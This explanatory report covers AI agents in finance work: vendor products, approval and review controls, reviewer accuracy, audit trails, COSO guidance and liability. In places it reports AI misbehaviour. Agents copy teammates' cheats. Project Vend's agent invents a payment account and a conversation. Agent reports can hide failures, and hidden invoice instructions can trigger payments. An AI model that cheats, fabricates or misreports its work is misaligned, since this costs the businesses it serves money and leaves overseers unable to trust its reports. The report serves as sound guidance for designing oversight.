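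Rejecting bad work may not be enough if other agents can see it. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When agents saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of them cheated. Most agents also copied a cheat labelled "rejected", and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had turned the cheat down. The cheating carried over to new problems. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

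Many billing systems would give agents a shared history of past cases so they handle similar invoices consistently. If that history includes a false balancing entry, other agents may copy it, even if a reviewer marked it as wrong. The harness can keep rejected entries in a separate log for auditors and show the agents only the corrected ones.

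## What do companies let finance agents do today?

Most current products let an agent read invoices and prepare accounting entries on its own, while a person decides whether the company owes the money. In a few pilots, the agent also sends the payment after someone approves the invoice.

The research firm Forrester describes accounts payable in 2026 as moving from rule-based automation toward "supervised autonomy". It says agents are most independent in reading invoices, which many organizations already leave entirely to software. Agents also match invoices with orders and deliveries and propose a solution when a match fails, so people see only the ambiguous cases. Fraud and risk management is at an earlier stage.

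Forrester also warns that "agentic branding is widespread, but real autonomy is not." Its public summary doesn't give the number of companies using such agents or the agents' error rates, so vendors' documentation is a better guide to what a product may do without approval.

Some of the firm's advice is also doubtful. The firm recommends starting with exceptions, among other tasks, and describes agents that propose solutions based on past outcomes. If a company's clerks have always written off small shortfalls, an agent that learns from them will propose writing off the customer's missing $100, even if nobody had a good reason to write off the earlier ones.

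### Recording supplier invoices

Microsoft's Payables Agent works inside an ERP system called Business Central. It watches a mailbox for PDF invoices and prepares bills from them. Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview* divides the work between the agent and a supervisor roughly as follows:

| Step | Who does it |
| --- | --- |
| Pick up the email and import the PDF | Agent |
| Review the email and the PDF | Person |
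| Extract the details and identify the supplier | Agent, with a person's help if it is unsure |
| Create a record for a new supplier | Agent, if a person tells it to |
| Review and unblock the new supplier | Person |
| Suggest accounts and other details for each line | Agent |
| Review the draft | Person, depending on the settings and the agent's confidence |
| Turn the draft into a purchase invoice | Agent |
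| Post the invoice to the ledger | Person |

By default, Microsoft's Payables Agent needs a person's approval for high-risk actions. Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent* lists creating a supplier and turning a draft into a purchase invoice as high-risk. Even after approval, the purchase invoice doesn't affect the ledger until someone posts it. The agent has its own user account, so a company can tell which changes the agent made.

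The preview release requires several review steps that Microsoft intends to make optional later. According to the FAQ, users can already skip the check on incoming emails. According to another version of the FAQ, administrators can choose whether the process includes turning drafts into invoices. These descriptions don't fully agree, so a company should check the settings in its own version of the software.

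The rule on new suppliers is stricter. When the agent creates a supplier, the software blocks the supplier until a person removes the block, and the agent can't approve suppliers. Microsoft notes that companies usually confirm a new supplier's bank account by calling its finance department, and that many need to do this to pass an audit. It also recommends a mailbox that suppliers can't write to directly, so that an employee sees each invoice and can spot fraud before forwarding it for the agent to process.

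The Payables Agent doesn't match invoices with purchase orders or detect anomalies. It would presumably draft a $5,200 bill from the supplier's invoice for 100 units at $52, leaving the reviewer to catch the missing units and the overcharge. *Automate the Gaps*, by Stoneridge Software, which sells Microsoft's products, describes the agent as supporting three-way matching, but Microsoft lists order matching among the features the agent lacks. The two may be describing different versions. A buyer could check by giving the agent an invoice that doesn't match its order.

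The agent uses the same pages as a human user, and if it gets an error message, it can change its entry and try again. This helps when a date is in the wrong format, but the agent could also change a correct figure because the software rejected it.

The agent can process up to 500 invoices a day, which saves the company the cost of typing them. But if reviewing each draft takes $4 of a person's working time, as in the earlier example, reviewing 500 drafts costs $2,000.

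Microsoft tested the agent on hundreds of invoice scenarios and compared its work with that of human reviewers. It also tested the agent on malicious invoices. But it gives no accuracy figures for either test, so customers can't tell from these tests whether the agent is ready to work without review. Customers can collect their own evidence by counting how often reviewers change the agent's drafts. This takes almost no extra work while people still review every draft, and it tests the agent on invoices from the customer's own suppliers.

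### Billing customers

SAP's *Billing Assistant* coordinates four agents for the other side of the business:

| Agent | What it does | Can it change records? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Billing Creation | Sorts the list of items due for billing and creates invoices | Yes |
| Billing Adjustment | Cancels invoices and creates new ones after a dispute or a user's request | Yes |
| Billing Anomaly | Flags unusual taxes and charges for review | No |
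| Billing Posting | Explains posting errors and recommends corrections | No |

The last column is based on SAP's short descriptions. SAP doesn't give default approval settings for any of the four agents on this product page, so "creates" could mean that an agent prepares an invoice for approval or that it sends one to the customer.

The approval settings matter most for the adjustment agent. Suppose the customer who paid $100 too little claims that some goods arrived damaged. The agent could cancel the $3,500 invoice and issue a new one for $3,400. The new invoice would match the payment, but the company would have given up $100 based only on the customer's claim. A company buying such a product should ask whether an agent can reduce an invoice without approval, by how much, and what evidence of damage it needs.

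### Paying invoices that people have approved

In October 2026, Visa, BILL and Billtrust began letting an agent complete payments. BILL sells software for paying bills, Billtrust runs websites where suppliers collect payments, and Visa supplies the payment technology. In their press release, published in Italian by La Provincia Unica TV (*Visa, BILL e Billtrust lanciano il primo progetto pilota live*, 2026), the companies call this the first live pilot of its kind.

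The pilot removes the tedious step of entering payment details in supplier portals, the websites through which many suppliers want customers to pay. Without it, an employee has to log in to the portal and enter the details after the company has approved an invoice. A company with 50 such suppliers may need 50 logins.

Radar Digital's *Visa, BILL and Billtrust test payments with AI agents* (2026) describes how an agent pays a supplier in the test. The buyer first approves the invoice and the payment instructions. BILL's agent, which is registered in a Visa directory, then goes to the supplier's portal with a token, a code that stands in for the buyer's payment details. Billtrust checks the agent's identity and lets it in without a password or a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to block bots. The agent completes the payment, and the supplier can see who authorized it.

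The agent makes very few of the decisions:

| Decision | Who makes it |
| --- | --- |
| Does the company owe this invoice? | Buyer |
| How should it pay, and under what conditions? | Buyer |
| May this agent use the portal? | Billtrust, using Visa's system |
| Will the supplier accept the payment? | Supplier, through its own rules |
| How to get through the portal and pay | Agent |

Business Standard's *Visa teams up with billing firms to enable AI-driven invoice payments* (2026) describes a pilot in which agents pay invoices "without the need for human authentication". Nobody has to log in or confirm anything at the moment of payment, but a person has already approved the invoice, so the agents aren't running unsupervised.

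Visa (2025) originally developed the Trusted Agent Protocol, the system that identifies the agent, with the internet company Cloudflare so that online shops could tell legitimate agents from malicious bots. It helps a portal establish which agent has arrived and what that agent may do, but it can't check whether the invoice is right. If someone approved the full $5,200 for the short delivery, the agent would pay it.

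Tokens reduce some risks. The agent never needs a shared password, so a hidden instruction can't make it reveal one. The money goes through the supplier's portal, so a forged email with a new bank account wouldn't redirect it. A fake supplier could still get paid if it had its own portal and a person approved its invoice. Visa is testing a separate service that checks whether a supplier is legitimate and plans to release it in 2027, according to FinWave Japan's *Visa、法人決済自動化に向けた3つの新機能を発表 AI分析や不正対策・自動決済実証を推進* (2026).

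The pilot processes real transactions, but only between participating companies. Radar Digital reports that the three companies haven't disclosed the number of payments, the amounts or a date for wider release. Without the number of payments, even a perfect record would be weak evidence of reliability. For example, ten payments without an error are consistent with a failure rate as high as 26%.

In June, Melio launched a network in which agents pay suppliers through the suppliers' existing billing systems (PYMNTS, *Melio Launches Agent-Powered B2B Network to Pay Suppliers Without New Portals*, 2026). On March 31, Visa and Ramp announced agents for paying corporate bills (PYMNTS, *Visa and Ramp Develop AI Agents for Corporate Bill Pay*).

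An agent from the Chinese company Lianlian has gone further in at least one purchase. finews.asia's *Visa and Lianlian Take Agentic AI Into B2B Payments* describes how the agent identified what a business needed, compared and recommended suppliers, ordered a product sample and paid. The business had set spending limits and approval conditions in advance.

This arrangement is riskier than BILL's because the same agent influences what the company buys, whom it buys from and whether it pays. Companies normally divide these jobs among several people (segregation of duties) so that one person's mistake or fraud can be caught by another. The three-way match also becomes weaker, because if the agent orders 1,000 units when the company needs 100, the order, the delivery and the invoice will still agree. One purchase of a sample can't show how often this would happen.

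### What "touchless" processing counts

Software companies often call processing "touchless" when no person handles a document. BILL describes touchless transactions as the future of its industry, and BILL's launch announcement for its agents imagines books that "balance automatically". The numbers that companies publish alongside such claims usually measure activity:

| Claim | What it counts | What it leaves out |
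| --- | --- | --- |
| BILL's AI has processed more than 1.3 billion documents | Documents | How many a person had to correct |
| Billtrust's platform has hundreds of specialized agents | Agents | What each may do alone, and how often it is right |
| Microsoft tested its agent on hundreds of scenarios | Test cases | How many the agent got right |
| The BILL, Visa and Billtrust pilot handles real payments | No number given | How many payments failed or went wrong |

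All four claims come from the companies that sell the products. The Billtrust claim appeared in Crowdfund Insider's *Billtrust Announces AI Product Enhancements* (2025), which relays the company's description.

A published touchless rate wouldn't measure accuracy. If software posts 900 of 1,000 invoices without a person handling them, the touchless rate is 90% whether 9 or 90 of those 900 are wrong.

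A company can even raise its touchless rate by checking less. The supplier's price of $52 is 4% above the agreed $50. If the company accepts differences of up to 2%, the software stops the invoice for a person to review. If it accepts up to 5%, the price passes without review, and the company would pay $200 too much even if all 100 units had arrived.

Before relying on such a rate, a buyer should therefore ask how many of the untouched invoices were wrong and who found the errors. The most useful answer would come from someone independent of the seller who checked a random sample against the original orders and deliveries. Forrester similarly advises companies to judge products more by their accuracy and matching success in real use than by demonstrations and feature lists.

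PYMNTS's *AI Agents Start Paying Invoices Inside Supplier Portals* (2026) reports that 31% of 2,474 small and mid-size businesses surveyed wanted AI from their financial institution to track expenses and bills. Only 21% wanted it to pay them, which is the step that is hardest to undo. These figures cover only what businesses want from financial institutions, so they don't show how many already use an agent from a software company.

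Many of the trials are also closed to outsiders. Digital Transactions reported in early 2026 that Ramp and three other companies were making purchases for consumers and businesses "in closed pilots". Companies considering buying such agents learn only what the participants choose to publish.

### Project Vend

Anthropic has published a much more detailed account of an agent's mistakes with money. In Project Vend, its model Claude ran a shop in the company's San Francisco office, with help from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems. The shop was a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for checkout.

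In the first phase, in early 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, who were mostly Anthropic employees. It could search the web, keep notes and ask people to restock the shelves. According to Anthropic, it was good at finding suppliers but lost money.

The agent took payments through the app Venmo, and for a time it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. This mistake would be serious in any billing department. A company can prevent it by having the harness fill in the bank details on every invoice from a fixed record.

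The agent also quoted prices for tungsten cubes without looking up what they cost, and sold them at a loss. It gave discounts to customers who asked, and gave some goods away. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that sold for $15 online, it only promised to keep the request in mind.

Correcting the agent in conversation didn't work for long. An employee questioned why the shop gave staff a 25% discount when 99% of its customers were staff. The agent agreed and announced a plan to eliminate discount codes, but was offering them again within days. It also made up a conversation about restocking with a person who didn't exist. An accounting agent that did this might post a bill at $52 based on a made-up phone call in which someone agreed to the price, so the harness should require a real email or record as evidence.

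In December, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reported on a second phase, which used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. The agent could now always see what the shop had paid for each item. It could also check prices in a web browser and send payment links to collect money before ordering. Anthropic made it check the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product. Prices went up and promised delivery times got longer, but both became more realistic.

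The shop did much better and mostly stopped having weeks with a loss. Anthropic considers the required procedures one of the most effective changes. But it also changed the models, tools and instructions over the same period, so the results can't show how much each change contributed.

Adding a second agent as manager helped less. The manager, called Seymour Cash, set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. A 25% discount on a $10 item costs the shop $2.50, while a full refund costs $10. Anthropic suspects that the shop began to make money despite the manager.

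A billing agent could cause the same problem if a company restricts only one way of giving money away. An agent that can't offer discounts may issue credit notes or write off debts instead. A single limit on the total of discounts, credit notes and write-offs would be safer.

The manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It used the same underlying model as the shopkeeper, and Anthropic found that it shared many of the shopkeeper's weaknesses. It also made at least one arithmetic error, telling the shopkeeper that sales so far of $2,649.20 left a gap of $12,287.25 to the $15,000 target. The gap was actually $12,350.80.

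The agents were still easy to fool. When an employee proposed fixing the price of onions for January, both agents were ready to go ahead with a contract for 400 pounds at $0.65. Another employee had to tell them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. The shopkeeper also accepted, without evidence, an employee's claim that a whole part of the company had voted for a particular name for the manager. A supplier could try the same thing by falsely claiming that someone had agreed to a higher price.

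These results come from models more than a year old, and many customers were trying to trick the agent for fun. Current models would probably make fewer of these mistakes. But even in the second phase, Anthropic gave the agent no way to pay for anything, so that it would always have to check with a person before buying.

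## What human checks are needed, and do they work?

Most current products rely on a person to approve what the agent has prepared. Approval protects a company only if the person sees the relevant evidence and notices when something is wrong, and in recent experiments people often didn't. A company therefore also has to limit the damage an agent could do if its reviewer approved everything.

### One agent doing four jobs

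Segregation of duties is meant to keep any one person from being able to start, approve, carry out and conceal a transaction, according to *Modernizing Segregation of Duties*, from the accounting firm BDO. In a typical company, one employee orders the goods, another records the delivery, a third posts the bill and a fourth releases the payment. A dishonest buyer who orders from a fake supplier still needs someone in the warehouse to confirm a delivery.

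A company can lose this protection gradually by giving an agent access to email to read invoices, then to the purchasing system to look up orders, then to the ledger and finally to payments. Each step is reasonable, but the agent's login can now create a supplier, order from it, post the bill and pay it. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can't Break* (2026) warns that such access can "collapse decades of financial controls into one identity." One hidden instruction in an invoice could then trigger every step from creating the supplier to paying it.

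The same thing can happen in billing. *Controlling the Agentic Finance Function* (2026), by the consultancy Uniqus, gives the example of a single login that can propose, justify and post a credit to a customer. An agent with that login could credit the customer's missing $100 and write its own reason for it.

To restore the separation, a company can give each agent its own login with only the permissions its task needs. One possible division looks like this:

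| Login | Can do | Can't do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Billing agent | Draft bills, and post those that match the order and delivery | Create suppliers, change bank details or pay |
| Payment agent | Pay approved suppliers for posted bills, up to $5,000 | Create or change bills |
| Finance manager | Approve new suppliers, larger payments and write-offs | Change the agents' settings |
| Administrator | Change the agents' instructions and limits | Approve bills or payments |

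COSO, which publishes a standard framework for internal controls, recommends in *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) that whoever configures an AI system should not also approve its output. Otherwise, an administrator could get a false invoice paid by raising the payment limit.

KPMG's *Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* (2026) warns that agents sharing one account weaken the audit trail. It adds that assigning roles to different agents may not keep those roles separate, because one agent may direct all the others. PwC's *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap* suggests checking each transaction from start to finish across every system, since each login can look harmless by itself. In the division of roles above, the payment agent should take its instructions from posted bills in the ledger. If it also accepted messages from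 the billing agent, the billing agent could in effect make payments.

### Is a second model a second opinion?

Giving agents separate logins doesn't make their judgments independent. KPMG points out that when agents share a model, one flaw can affect them all at once, whereas people on a team tend to miss different things.

Using a model from another developer to check an agent's work may help less than a company would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers that models gave to multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had been guessing. In another set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Having the same developer raised the agreement by only about 2 to 7 percentage points. More accurate models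 were also more likely to make the same mistakes as each other.

These models are now old, but a September 2026 study, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found something similar. AI graders of different kinds and from different vendors made correlated errors, and switching to each vendor's more expensive model didn't change that.

Several models can still find more errors than one. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems look for them. The best system caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. Litvak didn't count false alarms, which would also add up across systems. The seven errors that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper.

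### Where to put a person

A company can have people look at an agent's work at four points, and each leaves different errors undetected:

| Check | When a person looks | What the check misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approval of every action | Before each action | Problems the approval screen doesn't show, and those a tired reviewer overlooks |
| Approval above a threshold | Before large or unusual actions | Small errors, and large payments split into small ones |
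| Review of flagged exceptions | When the agent or a fixed rule reports a problem | Errors that neither noticed |
| Random sampling | Afterwards | Most rare errors, and it comes too late to stop a payment |

**Approval of every action** can still let problems through. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside that action. A reviewer who sees only "post bill, 95 units at $50" can't know that a colleague agreed to $52 by email. The reviewer might also approve a change of bank account on Monday and a payment on Friday, each of which looks ordinary on its own.

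**A threshold** saves work by letting small amounts through without review. If it were $5,000, nobody would check the $4,750 bill for the short delivery or a false invoice for $4,900, so the amount shouldn't be the only trigger for a review. *Keeping the human in the finance loop* (2026), by Braintree, a company that installs Microsoft's accounting software, suggests a second approval based on either the amount or the supplier's risk. It would leave decisions such as tax treatment, large write-offs and deals with new business partners entirely to people. COSO also warns of "threshold creep", in which a company automates more than it should as its thresholds shift.

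**An exceptions queue** contains only problems that have been detected. If the agent never opens an email about a new price, it has nothing to flag. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this problem for the US food-aid program by assuming that the AI couldn't detect some types of error. Even when the AI flagged every error it could detect, reviewing only the flagged cases brought 21 jurisdictions to their target error rate, compared with 27 when unflagged cases also received ordinary reviews.

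**A random sample** can reveal errors that neither the agent nor the rules flagged, but it is less likely to include rare ones. Suppose a company checks 200 of its 10,000 invoices each month. If 100 invoices are wrong, the sample has about an 87% chance of including at least one. If only 10 are wrong, the chance is about 18%. Sampling is therefore useful for measuring common errors but unreliable for catching rare, expensive ones.

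All four checks start from something the agent did, so they can miss an entry it should have made but didn't. COSO describes an accounting team whose AI recorded expected costs each month based on past invoices. When one supplier switched from monthly to quarterly bills, the AI stopped recording the monthly cost, so there was no invoice or entry for anyone to approve. The team found the gap only when it compared the month's totals with its expectations, and had to make an adjustment the following month. Checking entries against a list of suppliers who normally bill every month would catch the same problem earlier.

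### Reviewing 800 invoices a month

Suppose a company processes 10,000 invoices a month and the agent flags 8% of them. A reviewer who spends three minutes on each of the 800 flagged invoices needs 40 hours a month, about a quarter of a full-time job.

Three minutes is enough to compare a few figures but not to write to a supplier and read the reply. If one flagged invoice in ten takes half an hour instead, the total rises to 76 hours. The work also tends to bunch up. CFO Magazine gives the example of a person "rubber-stamping 200 exceptions at 6pm on day two of close." At three minutes each, reviewing those 200 properly would take ten hours.

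Now suppose that 200 of the 10,000 invoices contain an error, and that 150 of these errors are among the flagged invoices. The number left at the end depends heavily on how many of the 150 the reviewer catches:

| Reviewer's catch rate | Errors caught | Errors left in 10,000 invoices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 150 | 50 |
| 70% | 105 | 95 |
| 33% | 50 | 150 |
| 14% | 21 | 179 |

At 70%, the company still has 95 errors after a week of work, almost half of the original total. The reviewer saw and approved 45 of them, and the other 50 never reached the queue.

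Even a 70% catch rate may be optimistic. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarizes trials in which scientific reviewers read papers containing planted errors. In one, 203 reviewers found about a third of ten major errors. In another, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine, and short training courses helped only modestly. Checking an invoice against an order is much easier than reviewing a paper, so the comparison is loose, but it is a good reason to measure the catch rate rather than assume it.

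Reviewing all 10,000 invoices would take 500 hours. If reviewers still caught 70% of the errors, they would find 140, which is 35 more than in the flagged group, so each additional error would take about 13 hours to find. If an error costs $200, as in the earlier break-even example, the extra checks are worthwhile only if an hour of review costs less than about $15.

### How accountants respond to an AI's confidence

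A flag also works only if the person who reads it takes it seriously. The best field evidence on this is *Human + AI in Accounting* (2025), for which Choi and Xie surveyed 277 accountants and worked with a software company to analyze hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and midsize firms. The company's software suggests a category for each transaction and gives a confidence score.

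*Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025) reports that accountants who used AI appeared to be much more productive, supporting 55% more clients per week than those who didn't. The heaviest users spent 8.5 percentage points less of their time on data entry, a difference of about 3.5 hours in a 40-hour week. AI users also closed the books 7.5 days sooner each month, which would reduce the average from about 21.6 days after month-end to 14.1. Their ledgers were more detailed, with 12% more accounts in use.

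These differences don't prove that AI caused the improvement, because accountants and firms chose whether to use it, and busy, well-organized firms may have adopted it first. Choi and Xie planned an experiment with about 300 accountants partly for this reason. In a pilot, accountants randomly assigned to receive AI help categorized transactions faster and more accurately.

A more detailed ledger and a faster close are also weak evidence of accuracy. An accountant can put a transaction into a specific account and still choose the wrong one.

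MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive* reports that accountants tended to follow the AI's suggestions even on uncertain transactions, which is worrying for a company that relies on an exceptions queue. In the survey, 62% of accountants said they worried about errors in AI-generated reports, so the problem probably isn't that they think AI is always right.

According to Stanford GSB, senior accountants stepped in when the system's confidence dropped, while junior staff were more likely to accept an answer even when the software marked it as uncertain. More experienced accountants also used AI more for simple categorization and less for accruals, which need more judgment.

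This study suggests that companies should have someone senior review at least the most uncertain invoices in a queue of 800, though many would give the whole queue to their most junior clerk. The software in the study only made suggestions, and the surveys date from November 2024 and March 2025, so reviewers of today's more capable agents may behave differently. They could easily be less careful, because reviewers who seldom find mistakes have less reason to look for them.

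### Accepting the machine's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) separates errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it.

Experience helped radiologists resist wrong AI suggestions, as it did the accountants, but even very experienced radiologists got more than half of those cases wrong. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with an AI's suggested rating, which was deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% when the suggestion was right to 19.8% when it was wrong, and very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

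The effect was much smaller in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), where pathology experts made their own estimate before seeing the AI's. In 560 assessments, they changed a correct judgment to a wrong one 38 times, or about 7%. They also corrected 29 of their own mistakes after seeing the AI's advice. Under time pressure, they didn't give in to wrong advice more often, but their mistakes were larger. The two results aren't directly comparable, partly because the 560 assessments include cases where the AI was right. But other research cited in *Trusting the Tool* also finds that people rely less on bad advice if they decide first.

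A company could use this for the invoices it samples. The reviewer would see the order, the receiving record and the supplier's invoice, and enter the amount owed before seeing the agent's figure of $4,750. This takes longer than clicking "approve", so it makes most sense for the monthly sample and for large payments.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work. If approving a bill takes one click and rejecting it requires a form with six fields, reviewers will approve some bills they have doubts about.

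People can also trust a machine too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the US Military Academy with the general public and found automation bias rates of only 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. Gies Business (2026) reports that some auditors discount good AI-supported advice because it threatens their confidence in their own AI skills. Such distrust also costs money. Of the 800 flagged invoices in the example, 650 are correct, and a reviewer who wrongly changes 5% of those 650 adds about 30 errors.

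### Approving too often

People pay less attention to approval requests as they receive more of them, which researchers call approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test with 1,053 paid testers using a coding agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one approval request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

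Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the automatic check the default. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. A bookkeeper approving payments from the company's own account would probably be more careful. The automatic check looks for dangerous commands and wouldn't notice a wrong price. But the drop from 17% to 5% is relevant to anyone who has to approve hundreds of invoices in a row.

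Whether human checks work also seems to depend on what people are asked to approve. In ordinary use, Anthropic's customers rejected 3% of requests to approve a single action, but 39% of the plans the agent proposed. People may reject plans simply because they want something different, but a plan also gives them more to judge, as does a finished invoice. It makes sense to ask for one approval of the whole case, including the documents, the bill and the letter to the supplier, instead of a separate approval for each tool call.

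*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes an experiment in which letting people write their own rules didn't solve the problem of agent overreach. The 113 participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. For example, the agent tried to buy a $25 airport lounge pass and read the user's bank transactions.

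| How the agent got permission | Unrequested actions people approved when asked |
| --- | --- |
| A person approved every action | 40.3% |
| A model allowed some actions and asked about the rest | 46.1% |
| The user set rules in advance: allow, ask or never | 66.8% |

People who set rules chose "ask" in 114 of 140 cases, which postponed most decisions until the agent was waiting for an answer. They then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions. The comparison is imperfect because this group saw only the actions their rules sent to them, and Yan assigned some of its members later without randomization. The lesson for a company is to decide in advance where it can, because a rule such as "The agent may never change a supplier's bank account" still works when everyone is tired, unlike "ask first".

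Sending more cases to people can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer whose attention declines with each request, and finds that safety is highest when the system asks about only some actions. This result comes from a model, not from a study of real reviewers. In practice, some people stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and found that failures in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the approval request didn't show what the action would do.

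Over time, reviewers may also lose the skill they need. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people who seldom do a task themselves get worse at noticing when a machine does it badly. They recommend rotating reviewers and preserving their skills. COSO recommends periodically redoing reconciliations by hand, which would also give reviewers practice.

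A company can measure how many errors its reviewers catch by adding test invoices to the queue that contain known errors and that the software can't pay. If reviewers find 14 out of 20 errors, the estimate is 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 46% to 88%. With 20 planted errors a month for six months, and reviewers still finding 70%, the range would narrow to about 61% to 78%. If the rate is low, the company can shorten the queue, change the review screen or lower the limit on what the agent may do.

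### What a usable audit trail contains

Reviewers, auditors and managers all need to find out later what an agent did. PwC proposes a simple test, which is to pick a random transaction that an agent handled and try to reconstruct it from the first step to the final entry, across every system involved. For the short delivery, the record should include at least this:

| Part of the record | Example |
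| --- | --- |
| Who acted | The billing agent's login, its model version and the version of its instructions |
| What it read | Copies of the invoice, the order and the receiving record as they were that day |
| What it did | Each tool call, with its arguments, result and time |
| What the fixed rules found | Five units missing and a price $2 too high |
| Who approved it | The person's name, the time and what the screen showed |
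| What changed | The number and amount of the bill in the ledger |

COSO similarly recommends keeping the instructions, inputs, outputs, sources, model version and confidence scores. When someone overrides the agent, it recommends attaching the reason to the transaction.

The record should contain both the action the person approved and the action the software took. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites research on "approval laundering", in which the two differ. If someone approved a bill for $4,750 and the ledger shows $5,200, a fixed rule can detect the difference immediately.

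The harness and the accounting software should write this record, and the agent shouldn't be able to change it. The agent can add its own explanation, but only as an unverified claim. Mitchell and colleagues note that an agent's written reasoning may not be what led to its action, and that its reports can conceal failures, as in the tests of dishonest summaries described earlier. If the agent writes "purchasing confirmed the price of $52", the record should contain the confirming email.

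According to research cited in *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can also make reviewers rely too much on AI, but they can reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easier than doing the task alone. A link that opens the email at the relevant sentence is therefore more useful to a reviewer than a well-written paragraph about the email.

### What COSO and the accounting profession recommend

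COSO, the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission, published guidance on internal controls for generative AI on February 23, 2026, according to Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI*. COSO's five sponsors include the professional bodies for American public accountants, management accountants and internal auditors. The guidance applies COSO's 2013 framework rather than creating a separate one.

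COSO recommends human checking in proportion to the risk and doesn't require a person to approve everything. In its example, an agent posts reconciliations by itself, but only if its confidence in a match is above a tested threshold and the match breaks no policy. Everything else goes to a person, with enough context to judge it. COSO lets the company choose the threshold, but changing it requires approval from several people, followed by a check of sample entries.

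COSO also distinguishes between a person who checks the agent's work and one who only approves it. If an AI matches journal entries to documents, the company is relying on the AI when a manager approves the entries by looking only at its output, but not when the manager repeats the match for all or a sample of the entries. When a company relies on the AI for a control over its financial reporting, COSO expects it to keep stronger evidence, including the instructions, the model version and the reasons for the choice of samples. Many approvals in today's products would probably count as reliance, because the reviewer sees the agent's draft and never redoes the work.

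Other methods in the guidance include testing the AI on cases with known answers, comparing several models, monitoring output for unusual changes and hiring an outside reviewer. COSO names automation bias and alert fatigue among the risks, but a company that adopts COSO's recommendations still has to measure how many errors its reviewers catch.

Companies that use an agent built into their ERP system also depend on the vendor's controls. Vendors often provide a SOC 1 report, in which an independent auditor examines the controls that affect customers' financial reports. KPMG warns that a standard SOC 1 report may not address all of an agent's risks, and that a general AI certification usually doesn't cover the risks to financial reporting. Before turning on the agent, a company should check whether the vendor's SOC 1 report mentions it.

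## Who is responsible when an agent makes a mistake?

The company that uses an agent is usually responsible for the agent's mistakes and often has trouble passing the cost on to anyone else. The agent can't pay because it owns nothing. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026), existing US law also provides no way to hold the agent itself legally responsible.

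| Mistake | Who loses first | Who might have to cover the loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent overbills a customer | The customer, after paying | The company, which may have a claim against the software vendor |
| The agent pays a criminal | The company, which still owes the real supplier | The criminal, the bank, the vendor or an insurer |
| The agent misstates the accounts | The company, and any lender or investor who relied on the figures | For lenders and investors, the company and sometimes its executives; for the company, the vendor or an insurer |

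### Overbilling a customer

Suppose a customer agreed to pay $3,500 and the agent sends an invoice for $3,800. An invoice is a request for payment and doesn't change the agreed price, so a customer who pays it can claim the extra $300 back. The refund returns money the company was never owed, so the company's losses are the staff time, the damaged relationship and any penalty. If the customer never notices the error, the customer loses the $300.

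An agent can cost the company more by making a promise. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) is a model law that 49 of the 50 US states have adopted, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*. It covers "electronic agents", programs that start or answer transactions without a person reviewing each step. This definition fits AI agents well, although the drafters had much simpler software in mind. According to the act's official comments, such a program is a tool, and its user is responsible for the results.

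Under the version of the law in the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Automated Transactions*, two electronic agents can form a contract even if nobody reviewed their actions or the terms they agreed to. Suppose the supplier's agent asks for $52 a unit and the company's purchasing agent accepts by email. The company may then owe $4,940 for the short delivery instead of $4,750, even though no employee read the exchange.

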